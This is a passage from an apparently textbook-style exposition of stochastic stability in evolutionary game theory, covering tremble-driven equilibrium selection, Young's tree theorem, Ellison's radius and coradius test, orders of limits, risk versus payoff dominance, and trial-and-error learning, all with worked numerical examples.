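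Without trembles, the dormitory has two absorbing states. It ends up with A if at least four students start with A, and with B otherwise. These two sets of starting points are the basins of attraction of the two conventions.

Each student now has probability ε of ending up with the computer that the rule does not prescribe. Any group of students may tremble in the same period, so the number of A users can change from any value to any other. As in the two-player game, the process therefore has a single stationary distribution, whatever the starting point, in which the dormitory spends a positive share of time in each convention.

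There are eleven states, from no A users to ten, but two are enough for the calculation. As in Yildiz's version of the model, one can group the states by basin, because the basin alone determines what everybody intends to do next. There are 210 ways to choose four students out of ten and 120 ways to choose seven. For small ε, the probability of leaving each basin in a given period is therefore about

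- 210ε⁴ for B
- 120ε⁷ for A.

In the long run, moves from B to A must be as frequent as moves from A to B. The share of time in B's basin times 210ε⁴ therefore equals the share in A's basin times 120ε⁷, which gives

share of B / share of A ≈ (4/7)ε³.

The exact figures are close to this.

| ε | Chance of leaving B | Chance of leaving A | Share of time in B's basin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.12 | 0.00086 | 0.7% |
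| 10% | 0.013 | 0.0000091 | 0.07% |
| 1% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹² | 0.00006% |

Both kinds of exit become rarer as ε falls, but exits from A become rarer so much faster that B's share of time vanishes.

Let μ_ε(x) be the share of time that the process with tremble probability ε spends in state x. The state x is stochastically stable if the limit of μ_ε(x) as ε goes to zero is positive. In the dormitory, only the state in which all ten students use A is stochastically stable, and its share goes to one. The result would be the same if students reconsidered one at a time, because it would still take four trembles to upset B and seven to upset A.

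The concept comes from Foster and Young's 1990 paper *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*. The usual biological test of stability is whether a population resists a small invasion of mutants. They objected that this test does not capture the long-run effect of random shocks that never stop. Their noise acts directly on the population's shares, like weather that randomly favours one type or another. In the dormitory, the noise is in each person's choice, so the theorist can count the trembles needed to change the convention.

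### More than two conventions

The resistance of a transition is the power of ε in its probability. If trembles are equally likely, this is the number of trembles the transition requires, such as four or seven in the dormitory. Comparing two resistances is enough when there are only two conventions. With three or more, pairwise comparisons can mislead because a population may pass through one convention on the way to another.

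Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, proved a general theorem for such cases. In his model, people choose a best reply to incomplete information about past play and occasionally make mistakes. The theorem applies more widely, to any Markov chain in which each transition that requires trembles has a probability proportional, for small ε, to some power of ε.

1. Remove the trembles and find every set of states that the process never leaves. Each set is either an absorbing state or a group of states among which the process keeps moving.
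2. For each pair of sets, find the path from one to the other with the lowest total resistance.
3. Choose one set as the root. Draw one arrow out of each of the other sets, so that following the arrows always leads to the root. This is a tree. Add up the resistances of its arrows.
4. Find the lowest total for each possible root. The stochastically stable states are those in the set with the lowest total of all.

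The theorem rests on an exact formula that economists took from the mathematicians Freidlin and Wentzell. The share of time spent in a state is proportional to a sum over all the trees that lead to that state, in which each tree contributes the product of the transition probabilities along its arrows. Each product is a constant times ε raised to the tree's total resistance, so when ε is small, the trees with the lowest total resistance outweigh the others.

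The theorem also explains why trembles did not single out one outcome in the two-player A-or-B game. Without trembles, that game has three sets of states that play never leaves: both choose A, both choose B, and the endless swapping of players who don't match. One tremble is enough to move the players from either convention to swapping, or from swapping to either convention. The lowest total number of trembles is therefore two for every root, so all three sets keep a positive share of time in the limit.

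### Three computers

The trees matter in the example of a dormitory of 100 students with three kinds of computer and new payoffs. Computer B works well on its own, so its payoff is 6 whatever the other person uses. The payoffs for A and C depend on the other person's computer.

| | Other uses A | Other uses B | Other uses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pays | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| B pays | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C pays | 0 | 4 | 9 |

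Everyone using the same computer is a convention, whichever computer it is, because nobody gains by being the only one to switch. In each period, every student again chooses a best response to the other 99, and a student who trembles is equally likely to pick either wrong computer.

- From A to B takes 15 trembles. Each remaining A user then sees 84 others, so A pays 7 × 84/99 ≈ 5.94, which is less than 6.
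- From B to C takes 40. C then pays a B user (4 × 59 + 9 × 40)/99 ≈ 6.02.
- From C to B takes 34 if the trembles are onto A. Each remaining C user then sees 65 others, so C pays 9 × 65/99 ≈ 5.91. Trembles onto B would do less harm to C users, and it would take 61 of them.
- From B or C to A takes 86, because A needs a large majority to pay more than 6.

The cheapest route from A to C goes through B and takes 15 + 40 = 55 trembles, compared with 67 for a direct jump. The cheapest trees are then

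| Root | Arrows | Total resistance |
|---|---|---|
| A | C to B (34), B to A (86) | 120 |
| B | A to B (15), C to B (34) | 49 |
| C | A to B (15), B to C (40) | 55 |

B has the lowest total, so as ε goes to zero the students spend almost all their time using B and earning 6, although C would give them 9. The share of time they spend on C is of order ε⁶.

If A were not on sale, C would win, because it would take 61 trembles to leave C and only 40 to leave B. With A on sale, B wins even though hardly anybody uses A, because accidental purchases of A hurt C users but not B users. The theorem identifies which convention survives, but that convention need not be the best one. The next section examines when it is.

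### Radius and coradius

The number of trees grows quickly, from three per root with three conventions to 125 with five. Ellison (2000), in *Basins of Attraction*, introduced a test that often makes the trees unnecessary. It uses two numbers, the radius and the coradius, which Norman (2003), in *Step-by-Step Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, restates along with the theorem. The radius of a convention is the smallest number of trembles that takes the population out of its basin of attraction. Each other state has a smallest number of trembles needed to reach the convention from it, and the coradius is the largest of these numbers. A convention with a large radius lasts once people have adopted it, and one with a small coradius is easy to reach from anywhere.

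If a convention's radius is larger than its coradius, every stochastically stable state belongs to that convention. In the dormitory of ten, A has a radius of 7 and a coradius of 4. In the dormitory with three computers, B has a radius of 40, since the way out that takes the fewest trembles leads to C. Its coradius is 34, the number of trembles needed to reach B from C. Every stochastically stable state therefore belongs to B, and there is no need to draw trees to show this.

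Ellison also gives a more powerful version of the test for populations that change in steps. Going from A to C takes 55 trembles, but they need not all happen together. After the first 15, the students settle on B and can stay there until 40 of them tremble onto C in the same period. The wait is therefore of order 1/ε¹⁵ + 1/ε⁴⁰, which for small ε is far shorter than 1/ε⁵⁵. The modified coradius accounts for this by subtracting the radius of every convention at which the path stops along the way. For the path from A to C this gives 55 − 40 = 15. The test remains valid when the modified coradius replaces the ordinary one, and the modified coradius also limits how fast the expected wait for the convention can grow as ε falls.

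Passing the test is sufficient for stability, but not necessary. If no convention passes, one has to go back to the trees.

### Taking the noise away too early

All these results let time run to infinity first and ε go to zero afterwards. Suppose the ten students start with B, and fix a date T, however distant. The probability that anybody has trembled by then is at most 10εT, which goes to zero with ε. If ε goes to zero first, the students therefore still use B at date T, and the same is true of every later date. In symbols, the probability of finding them in B's basin satisfies

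lim (ε → 0) lim (T → ∞) = 0, but lim (T → ∞) lim (ε → 0) = 1.

In the second case history decides, exactly as it does without trembles.

In a real population, the number of periods T is finite and the mistake probability ε is above zero, so the outcome depends on both. At ε = 1 percent, the students have only about a 0.2 percent chance of having left B after 1,000 periods, but they have almost certainly left it after 5 million. More generally, the long-run prediction applies only if T is large compared with 1/ε⁴.

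Binmore and Samuelson (1994), in *Muddling Through*, distinguish four time spans for this reason. In the short run, a population hardly moves from where it started. In the medium run, it begins to respond to payoffs. In the long run, it may reach an equilibrium, and which one depends on where it started. In the ultralong run, shocks move it between equilibria so often that its history no longer matters. The "long-run equilibrium" of Mailath and colleagues is an ultralong-run equilibrium in these terms.

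A very large population can remove the effect of trembles, just as a very small ε can. With ε at 10 percent, ten students leave the worse convention with probability 1.3 percent per period. A hundred students leave it only if at least 34 tremble in the same period, which has a probability of about 7 in 100 billion. By the law of large numbers, the share of students who tremble is likely to be closer to 10 percent in a larger dormitory, so it is less likely to reach the third that a change requires.

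Sandholm's survey *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (not the Foster and Young paper of the same title) gives the general result. Over any fixed stretch of time, as the number of people goes to infinity, the population's path becomes almost certain to stay close to the solution of a differential equation. That solution depends on where the population started, so if the number of people goes to infinity before time does, the starting point determines the outcome even though ε is positive. Binmore and Samuelson let time go to infinity first so that averaging over many people does not hide the shocks on which the ultralong run depends.

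The choice affects which populations count as stable. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) studies a population of AI agents that trade with one another and can share their output with humans or use it to expand. One type of agent shares, and trades only with agents that follow the same rule. In the large-population limit, rare selfish mutants cannot invade a population of this type. But with a finite population and continuing mutation, several mutants can appear together, and the type is no longer stable because the selfish types have a larger basin of attraction.

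### Large populations and small trembles

Once time has gone to infinity, two limits may remain, one in the number of people N and the other in ε. In the two-computer dormitory their order makes no difference. With N students, leaving B takes about N/3 trembles and leaving A takes about 2N/3. The probability of exactly k trembles is the number of ways to choose k students, times εᵏ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵏ. There are as many ways to choose a third of the students as to choose two thirds, so these numbers cancel when one divides the second probability by the first. This leaves

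(ε/(1 − ε))^(N/3).

This ratio, which approximates the time spent in B's basin relative to A's, goes to zero if ε shrinks with N fixed, or if N grows with ε fixed at any small value. At a tremble rate of 10 percent, the share of time in B's basin is about 1 in 1,400 with ten students and roughly 1 in 10³² with a hundred. A large population therefore leads to the same conclusion without the assumption that players are almost perfect.

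Sandholm proves that the two orders of limits agree for all games with two actions if people follow a noisy best-response rule, which means they choose the better action with a probability that goes to one as the noise vanishes. Under such a rule, mistakes that lose more payoff may be rarer than those that lose less. In *Orders of limits for stationary distributions, stochastic dominance, and stochastic stability* (2010), Sandholm extends the result to cases in which N and ε approach their limits together. Binmore and Samuelson find that the orders also agree in a model of imitation if the game has two strict equilibria.

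Even when both orders of limits select the same convention, they differ about what people are doing at a given moment. If ε goes to zero first, everybody uses A almost all the time, whereas if N goes to infinity first, a share ε of people are always using B by accident. With 1,000 students and a tremble rate of 1 percent, the probability that nobody has just trembled is about 1 in 23,000. The review *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* makes the general point that, with many players, one observes a stochastically stable configuration only if mistakes are extremely rare.

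With more than two actions, the calculations become harder because a population can leave an equilibrium in many directions. Taking ε to zero before N goes to infinity gives the small noise double limit, and the reverse order gives the large population double limit. *Large deviations and stochastic stability in population games* surveys the methods for both. *Large deviations and stochastic stability in the small noise double limit* (Sandholm and Staudigl, 2016) replaces the count of trembles with a measure of the unlikelihood of a continuous path through the possible population shares, and looks for the most likely path from one equilibrium to another. *Sample Path Large Deviations for Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Sandholm and Staudigl, 2015) keeps the amount of noise fixed and works out how quickly the probability of an unusual path falls as the population grows. It also describes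 the stationary distribution when the population's average motion leads to a single state from every starting point.

### When the order changes the answer

The two orders can give opposite results if people learn by imitation. Sandholm's example, based on work by Binmore and Samuelson, uses a game in which each player does better by choosing a different action from the other.

| | Other chooses X | Other chooses Y |
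|---|---|---|
| X pays | 1 | 2 |
| Y pays | 3 | 1 |

In the population's only Nash equilibrium, two thirds of people choose Y, and both actions have a payoff of 5/3. From time to time, each person looks at a randomly chosen member of the population and copies that person's action at a rate proportional to its payoff. People also switch actions at a small rate ε regardless of what they see.

If everybody chooses Y, each person earns 1, and anyone who switched to X would earn 2. But imitators can copy only what somebody else is doing, so without trembles they never try X. This is lock-in, and unlike the conventions in the dormitory, it is not an equilibrium of the game.

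Sandholm computed the stationary distribution for several values of N and ε.

| People | ε | Where the population spends its time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | Widely spread, most often with 64% choosing Y |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | Close to 63% choosing Y |
| 100 | 0.00001 | Mostly around 68% choosing Y, but 4.6% of the time with everybody choosing Y |
| 100 | 0.0000001 | 83% of the time with everybody choosing Y |

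If N goes to infinity first and ε then goes to zero, the population ends up at the Nash equilibrium, with two thirds choosing Y. If ε goes to zero first, everybody chooses Y all the time, and increasing N afterwards does not change this.

The result depends on how often X dies out by chance compared with how often people tremble. When people choose both actions, a run of chance imitations can wipe out X, even though the payoffs push the population back towards the equilibrium. The probability of such a run barely depends on ε once ε is small, but it falls rapidly as N grows. After X has disappeared, only a tremble can bring it back. A single tremble may be enough, since the person who trembles earns more than everybody else and others start to copy. But if trembles are much rarer than accidental extinctions, the population spends most of its time without X.

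For 100 people, Sandholm's figures imply that the two outcomes take up equal shares of time when ε is about one in two million. Sandholm's formula in *Revision Protocols, Orders of Limits, and Stochastic Stability* implies that the chance of losing X shrinks roughly like e^(−0.11N). With 200 people, ε would therefore have to fall to about one in 150 billion before lock-in took up half the time.

Sandholm concludes that the large population limit is more likely to be the relevant one in economics, where the probability of a mistake may not be very small. In biology, where mutations can be very rare, the choice is less clear. Binmore and Samuelson also prefer to let the population size N go to infinity first, because the reverse order can leave a population stuck without an action that has died out by accident.

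Sandholm (2012), in *Stochastic Imitative Game Dynamics with Committed Agents*, removes the conflict with a small change to the model, adding at least one person for each action who always takes that action. Imitators then always have somebody taking each action to copy, so neither action can disappear, and the two orders give the same result.

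## Does the equilibrium that survives have to be the better one?

Vanishing trembles selected the best convention in the dormitory with two computers, but not in the one with three. They can also select the worse of two conventions. Mailath and colleagues proved that in a symmetric coordination game with two actions, equally likely trembles and a large enough population lead to the risk-dominant equilibrium, where each player's action is the best response to someone equally likely to choose either action. This equilibrium can differ from the payoff-dominant one, which gives every player a higher payoff.

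### A safe action and a better one

Suppose a hundred people meet at random in pairs. Action 1 might be a joint venture that fails unless both partners commit. Action 2 might be a business that a person can run alone but does better if the other person runs one too.

| | Other chooses 1 | Other chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 pays | 8 | 0 |
| Action 2 pays | 4 | 6 |

The game has two conventions. Everyone can choose action 1, for a payoff of 8 each, or everyone can choose action 2, for a payoff of 6 each. The first convention is payoff-dominant, but the second is risk-dominant because action 2 has the higher average payoff against someone who chooses by tossing a coin (5, compared with 4 for action 1).

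If a share x of the population chooses action 1, that action pays 8x on average and action 2 pays 4x + 6(1 − x) = 6 − 2x. Action 1 is therefore better only if x is above 60 percent. It takes trembles by 40 percent of the population to leave the 8 convention and by 60 percent to leave the 6 convention. With exactly a hundred people, who each respond to the other 99, the numbers are 40 and 61. By the same calculation as in the dormitory of ten, for small ε,

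time in the 8 convention / time in the 6 convention ≈ (40/61)ε²¹.

Vanishing trembles thus lead the population to the worse outcome. A population that began in the convention that pays 8 would have stayed there without trembles, but with them it eventually leaves and spends almost all of its time earning 6.

For the general case, let a and d be the payoffs from matching on actions 1 and 2. Let b be what action 1 pays in a mismatch, and c what action 2 pays. Action 1 is better if its share exceeds

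x* = (d − b) / [(a − c) + (d − b)].

In a population of N, leaving convention 1 takes about (1 − x*)N trembles and leaving convention 2 takes about x*N. The convention with the larger basin of attraction therefore survives, provided the population is large enough that rounding to whole people doesn't produce a tie. Convention 2 has the larger basin if x* is above one half, which means that d − b is larger than a − c. This is also the condition for action 2 to do better against an opponent who plays each action with probability one half.

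Only the differences a − c and d − b matter, because they are what a person loses by choosing the wrong action. Suppose we added 1,000 to the payoff from both actions whenever the other person chose action 1. The better convention would then give each person 1,008 and the worse one still 6. No best response would change, so the population would still spend almost all its time in the worse convention.

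If convention 1 pays more, the two criteria agree when a − d is larger than c − b, meaning that the gain from coordinating on the better action exceeds the advantage of the other action in a mismatch. Here the gain is 2 and the advantage is 4, so they disagree. If action 2 paid less than 2 in a mismatch, the convention that pays 8 would survive. In the dormitory of ten, a mismatch paid nothing to either student, so the criteria had to agree.

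The theorem also relies on every tremble being equally likely, and unequal rates can reverse the result.

### Small samples and lucky meetings

In Young's model of adaptive play, each person sees a random sample of what people in the other role did recently and chooses the best response to it. Suppose the sample contains seven choices in the 8/6 game. Action 1 is the best response if at least five of them were action 1. Three mistakes in the same sample are therefore enough to move people from action 1 to action 2, but the reverse takes five, so the 6 convention survives again. The mistakes don't have to happen in the same period, since they stay in the record for a while and several people can sample them. Binmore and Samuelson note that models of this kind, in which people normally choose a best response, always select the risk-dominant equilibrium in such games.

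Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996) obtained the opposite result in *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching* by changing how people meet. In their model, each person plays one randomly chosen partner, and then the action with the higher average payoff in those actual meetings spreads.

Suppose two people in the 6 convention tremble onto action 1 and happen to meet each other. They earn 8 each while everybody else earns 6. If everyone then imitates the more successful action, the whole population moves to the 8 convention. With a hundred people, the two who trembled meet with probability 1/99. This doesn't depend on ε, so the move has a resistance of only 2. (If people revise one at a time, the resistance is 3. Three users of action 1 can't all be paired with one another, so they average at most 16/3 and need a fourth.)

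Leaving the 8 convention is much harder. Suppose 33 people tremble onto action 2 and each meets a user of action 1, the matching that lowers action 1's average payoff the most. The 33 earn 4 each, but the 67 users of action 1 still average 8 × 34/67 ≈ 4.06. Leaving takes at least 34 trembles, so the 8 convention survives.

The better convention survives because a few people can be lucky in whom they meet, even without trembles. Imitation alone doesn't explain its survival. If people played all 99 others before comparing averages, action 1 would need 61 users to come out ahead, as it does under best response.

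Miękisz, in *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players*, shows that the result depends on population size. Suppose action 2 paid 7.8 instead of 4 in a mismatch. In a population of 40, one person who trembles onto action 2 earns 7.8. That person's partner earns nothing, which lowers the average for action 1 to about 7.795. A single tremble can therefore upset the convention that pays 8, while it still takes two to upset the other convention, so the risk-dominant equilibrium survives.

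A very large population can also reverse the result. Miękisz keeps ε small but fixed and lets people revise one at a time, or independently with a low probability. If the population is large enough, nearly everyone uses the risk-dominant action nearly all the time. As the number of random pairs grows, average actual payoffs approach the expected ones, and a long run of lucky meetings becomes less likely than the trembles it would replace. A large population stays with the better convention only when everybody revises at once, because one lucky meeting is then enough to move them all.

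### Learners who muddle through

Binmore and Samuelson's muddlers learn by imitation rather than by calculating best responses. From time to time, a muddler compares the average payoff from the latest meetings, plus a random amount of good or bad luck, with a fixed aspiration level. If the total falls short, the muddler abandons the current action and copies a randomly chosen person. Trembles are copying mistakes, needed only to bring back an action that has died out. Otherwise, the noise that moves the population between conventions comes from learning itself.

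Let g₁(x) and g₂(x) be the probabilities that a user of each action abandons it when a share x of the population uses action 1. In a large population, the 8 convention survives if

average of ln g₂(x) > average of ln g₁(x),

where both averages run over all x from 0 to 1. The logarithms come from multiplying the chances of all the small steps between the two conventions. At each step, the number of people who use action 1 is more likely to rise than to fall back if users of action 2 are the more likely to give up.

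Either equilibrium can survive in the 8/6 game. In both columns below, a hundred people play, and luck is equally likely to take any value in its range.

| | Aspiration 4, luck from −5 to 5 | Aspiration 6, luck from −2.5 to 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of abandoning an action that pays 8 | 10% | 10% |
| ... that pays 6 | 30% | 50% |
| ... that pays 4 | 50% | 90% |
| ... that pays 0 | 90% | 100% |
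| Averages of ln g₂ and ln g₁ | −0.93 and −0.83 | −0.37 and −0.42 |
| Long-run result | About 10,000 times as long at 6 as at 8 | About 250 times as long at 8 as at 6 |

People who aspire to 6 are often dissatisfied in the 6 convention, so that convention is easy to leave. In the 8 convention they give up their action only a tenth of the time. Anyone there who has drifted onto action 2 gives it up nine times in ten.

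Binmore and Samuelson use a comparison by Drew Fudenberg and Christopher Harris to explain why their results differ from those of Mailath and colleagues. A population of best responders needs enough simultaneous trembles to jump over a basin of attraction, so only the basin's size matters. Muddlers have to swim upstream through the basin, so the strength of the current, meaning the pull back toward the equilibrium, matters too. A larger basin can therefore be easier to leave than a smaller one if its current is weaker.

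If one equilibrium is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, the two criteria agree, and Binmore and Samuelson prove that muddlers select it. They also let learning rules compete, and find conditions under which the surviving rules again select the risk-dominant equilibrium. They think this sensitivity to the learning rule shows that the setting in which people learn a game can affect which equilibrium they reach, and they don't regard it as a defect of the theory.

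### Content and discontent players

Some learning rules are designed to find good outcomes. Engineers want such rules for systems like wind farms, where each turbine slows the wind that reaches the ones behind it and nobody has an accurate model of the whole farm. In one such rule, trial-and-error learning, each player knows only their own past actions and payoffs, and has a mood that determines how readily they experiment.

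Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, examine a version with two moods. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

- A content player repeats their usual action with probability 1 − εᶜ and tries another with probability εᶜ, where c is at least the number of players. The chance of a tremble is therefore εᶜ, not ε.
- If their action and payoff are both the usual ones, they stay content. If either has changed, they accept the new action and payoff u as their usual ones with probability ε^(1−u). Otherwise they become discontent.
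- A discontent player picks an action at random and becomes content with it with probability ε^(1−u).

Suppose two players play the 8/6 game with all payoffs divided by 10, and c is 2. Both start content with action 2 and a payoff of 0.6.

1. One player tries action 1, which has probability ε². This player earns 0 and the other earns 0.4.
2. Both payoffs have changed. The player who experimented accepts a payoff of 0 with probability ε, and the other accepts 0.4 with probability ε^0.6. For small ε, both players almost certainly become discontent instead.
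3. Both now choose at random, so they both pick action 1 a quarter of the time. Each accepts the payoff of 0.8 with probability ε^0.2.

The move from the 6 convention to the 8 convention therefore has a resistance of 2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 2.4. The move back also begins with one experiment, but each player then has to accept a payoff of 0.6, which has probability ε^0.4, so the resistance is 2 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 2.8. The players are equally likely to leave either convention, but once discontent, they are more likely to settle on the one with the higher payoff.

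The ratio of time spent in the 6 convention to time spent in the 8 convention is roughly ε^0.4, which is about 0.16 at ε = 1 percent and 0.025 at ε = 0.01 percent. As ε approaches zero, the share of time spent in the better convention approaches one, but the time spent in the worse one doesn't become negligible until ε is very small.

The important step is that acceptance depends on the size of the payoff. Block, Fudenberg and Levine (2019), in *Learning dynamics with social comparisons and limited memory*, study learners who become discontent when they earn more than some tolerance below the best-paid person in their population, and then choose at random until they do about as well as that person. Under either convention, everyone who follows it does as well as anyone can, so nobody is discontent with earning 6. Block and colleagues find that the surviving equilibrium is the one that takes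 the most trembles to leave, which in large populations playing the 8/6 game is again the 6 convention.

Shah and Marden restate a general theorem that if everybody follows the rule with two moods, only outcomes with the highest total payoff are stochastically stable. The game must be interdependent, meaning that any group of players can affect the payoff of somebody outside the group. If one player's payoff did not depend on the others, they could not make that player discontent with an action that harmed them.

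The outcome with the highest total need not be an equilibrium. Shah and Marden use a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperating pays | 0.5 | 0 |
| Defecting pays | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Defecting is always better for the individual, but two players who follow the rule spend almost all their time cooperating. If one defects, the other's payoff falls and that player becomes discontent. The discontent player's random choices then disturb the defector's payoff too.

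*Improved Trial and Error Learning for Random Games* (Taupin, Leturc and Le Martret, 2025) starts from a version with two more moods, hopeful and watchful. A player in either mood keeps their usual action for another round before deciding how to respond to a change in payoff. This version favours the Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff, so it would select the 8 convention in the 8/6 game but mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. If there is no equilibrium without randomising, it favours a compromise between total payoff and stability.

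The improvement by Taupin and colleagues uses the fact that payoffs cannot exceed 1. A content player who already gets 1 cannot gain by experimenting, so in the new version that player stops experimenting. If some combination of actions gives every player a payoff of 1, it becomes an absorbing state, and the players reach it with probability one.

When payoffs are random, a content player may mistake bad luck for a change in the others' behaviour. Taupin and colleagues have players repeat an action for many rounds, average the payoffs, and treat averages in the same narrow band as equal. Suppose an action pays 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, and the band runs from 0.5 to 0.7. An average over 100 rounds falls outside this band about 4 percent of the time, and an average over 1,000 rounds does so less than once in a billion times. If the players choose the number of rounds and the width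 of the bands suitably, the rule selects approximately the same outcomes as it does when payoffs are not random.

### One player who breaks the rule

The efficiency of the two-mood rule depends on everybody following it. Shah and Marden examine what happens if one player doesn't. A player who always acts at random keeps changing the others' payoffs, so the others are discontent almost all the time and never settle.

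In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates no matter what happens can lower the total payoff. The other player gets 0.5 from cooperating and 0.8 from defecting, so they settle on defecting, and the total falls from 1 to 0.8. The player who always cooperates never becomes discontent, and so cannot disturb the partner who takes advantage of them.

A selfish player can do better than either. Suppose the chance of accepting a payoff u is ε^(b(1−u)), where a larger b makes a player harder to satisfy. If one player uses b = 1 and the others use b = 1/2, the process behaves as if the first player's payoff counted double. Mutual cooperation then scores 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5. The outcome in which the player with b = 1 defects and the other cooperates scores 0 + 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, so the players end up there instead. If the others already use the largest b allowed, a selfish player can switch to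 a rule that makes them restless at any payoff below their maximum. Shah and Marden prove that this guarantees the selfish player their highest payoff in the long run.

Redesigning the rule does not solve the problem. Shah and Marden consider any rule that uses only a player's own past actions and payoffs and that leads to the highest total payoff when everybody follows it. One player can follow such a rule with invented payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, this player could treat 0.8 as 0.9, 0.5 as 0.02 and 0.2 as 0.01. The rule then maximises the sum of the other player's true payoff and the first player's invented one. That sum is 0.52 when both cooperate and 0.9 when the first player defects alone, so the first player earns 0.8 instead of 0.5. Shah and Marden also prove that no rule of this kind can cope with a stubborn or random player in every interdependent game, and suggest that communication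 may be necessary.

These theorems prove that some game defeats every such rule, but other games may not. In the 8/6 game, neither player has a selfish reason to deviate from the 8 convention, because 8 is the most either can earn. But if one player always chooses action 2, perhaps because of a fault, the other can earn only 0 or 6, and the two can't reach the 8 convention.

### Attitudes to risk

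So far, people have judged uncertain payoffs by their average. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, ask what happens if a whole population is cautious or adventurous. People in their model value a random payoff R at

(1/β) ln E[e^(βR)],

where E stands for the expected value. A positive β gives more weight to good results, so the person is risk-seeking. A negative β gives more weight to bad ones, so the person is risk-averse. As β approaches zero, the formula approaches the ordinary average. The uncertainty here is about whom one will meet. People revise one at a time, choose the action they value most, and tremble with equal probability everywhere.

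Their formula for the share of action 1 at which people are indifferent is the earlier formula for x*, with each payoff u replaced by e^(βu). In the 8/6 game, it gives the following results.

| β | Trembles needed to leave the 8 convention | Trembles needed to leave the 6 convention | Survivor |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.14 | 30% of the population | 70% | 6 |
| 0 | 40% | 60% | 6 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 40% | 8 |

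The cutoff solves e^(8β) − e^(4β) = e^(6β) − 1, which gives β ≈ 0.14. At this β, people value a coin toss between 0 and 8 at about 5.07, although it pays only 4 on average. They value a toss between 4 and 6 the same, so both actions look equally good when the other person is equally likely to choose either. A mild taste for risk would therefore not be enough for the better equilibrium to survive.

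Mohammadi and colleagues prove that a single cutoff of this kind exists whenever the payoff-dominant equilibrium differs from the maximin equilibrium, whose action has the better worst case. A large population selects the payoff-dominant equilibrium above the cutoff and the maximin equilibrium below it. If one equilibrium is both payoff-dominant and maximin, it survives whatever people's attitude to risk. The same pattern holds if mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer, though the cutoff may change. With more than two actions, the corresponding results cover only sufficiently strong attitudes to risk, and they require one equilibrium to be clearly best on the relevant criterion.

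### Waiting for a partner to tremble

People often prepare before they act, and others can see the preparations. Kuhle (2026) uses this to give trembles a different role in *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*. Two hunters each prepare for stag or hare and then get a noisy signal of what the other has prepared. The hunt takes place only if both agree to go ahead. Otherwise they start again after a short delay, which slightly lowers the value of the eventual payoff. The payoffs below come from one of Kuhle's numerical examples.

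| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag pays | 4 | 0.1 |
| Hare pays | 3 | 2.9 |

Hunting hare together is risk-dominant, and without trembles it is an equilibrium of the game with scouting. If one hunter prepares for stag by mistake in 1 percent of rounds and goes ahead with it, the other can prepare for stag every time and wait to hunt until the signal shows that the partner has also prepared for stag.

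This plan is worthwhile only if signals are accurate and delay reduces payoffs only slightly. Suppose payoffs lose 0.1 percent of their value with each round of delay. If signals are right 99.9 percent of the time, waiting for a stag hunter is worth about 3.35, compared with 2.90 for hunting hare at once. If signals are right 99 percent of the time, half of the encouraging ones are false, and the plan is worth only about 1.95.

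Kuhle proves that if each hunter trembles towards stag with a fixed positive probability, the probability that they end up hunting stag goes to one in every equilibrium as signals become perfect and delay becomes costless. If the tremble probability instead went to zero while the accuracy of the signals and the cost of delay stayed fixed, the wait for a tremble would become too long and hunting hare would remain an equilibrium. In Kuhle's model, one hunter's tremble is enough because the other can recognise it and act on it before the hunt begins, whereas a population of best responders needs many trembles at once.

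Kuhle's theorem assumes that hunting hare has a higher payoff when the other hunter goes for stag. This isn't true of action 2 in the 8/6 game, so the theorem doesn't apply there directly. The result also depends on each hunter being able to refuse to go ahead with the hunt. If either can force it to go ahead without lowering their own payoff, someone who has prepared for hare can leave a stag hunter with 0.1, and hunting hare together is again an equilibrium as long as trembles are rare. To rule this out, forcing the hunt must lower the forcer's payoff by a large amount, and more than 3, the most a hare hunter can earn, is enough.

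## What if some mistakes are more likely than others?

In the 8/6 game, equally likely trembles lead to the convention that pays 6. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, question whether trembles would be equally likely. If trembles are experiments, people who already earn 8 have little reason to experiment, because nothing in the game pays more. People who earn 6 might experiment in the hope of reaching the better convention.

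### Reversing the result

Suppose each of a hundred people trembles with probability ε when the population is in the basin of the 6 convention, but with probability ε^α when it is in the basin of the 8 convention. If α is above 1, trembles are rarer in the 8 basin, and they also vanish faster. It still takes 40 trembles to leave the 8 convention and 61 to leave the 6 convention. The probabilities of leaving are therefore of order ε^(40α) and ε^61, and for small ε,

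time in the 8 convention / time in the 6 convention ≈ (40/61)·ε^(61 − 40α).

If α is 1, the power is 21 and the ratio goes to zero, as before. If α is above 61/40 (1.525), the power is negative, so the ratio grows without limit as ε shrinks and the 8 convention survives. In a very large population, leaving a convention takes 40 or 60 percent of the people, so the cutoff approaches 3/2.

The tremble rates don't have to differ much. If ε is 1 percent and α is 1.6, people tremble about once in 1,600 periods in the 8 basin and once in 100 in the 6 basin. The population then spends several hundred thousand times as long at 8 as at 6. The 8 convention still has the smaller basin, but Bergin and Lipman call such a basin deeper because the trembles that lead out of it are less likely.

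If α is exactly 1.525, the powers of ε cancel and both conventions survive. How the population divides its time then depends on the constant c in the 8 basin's tremble rate, c·ε^1.525. For all small ε, the ratio of time spent at 8 to time spent in the other convention is (40/61)/c⁴⁰. The population spends about half its time in each convention if c is 0.99, and about 89 percent of its time at 8 if c is 0.94.

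### Any outcome can survive

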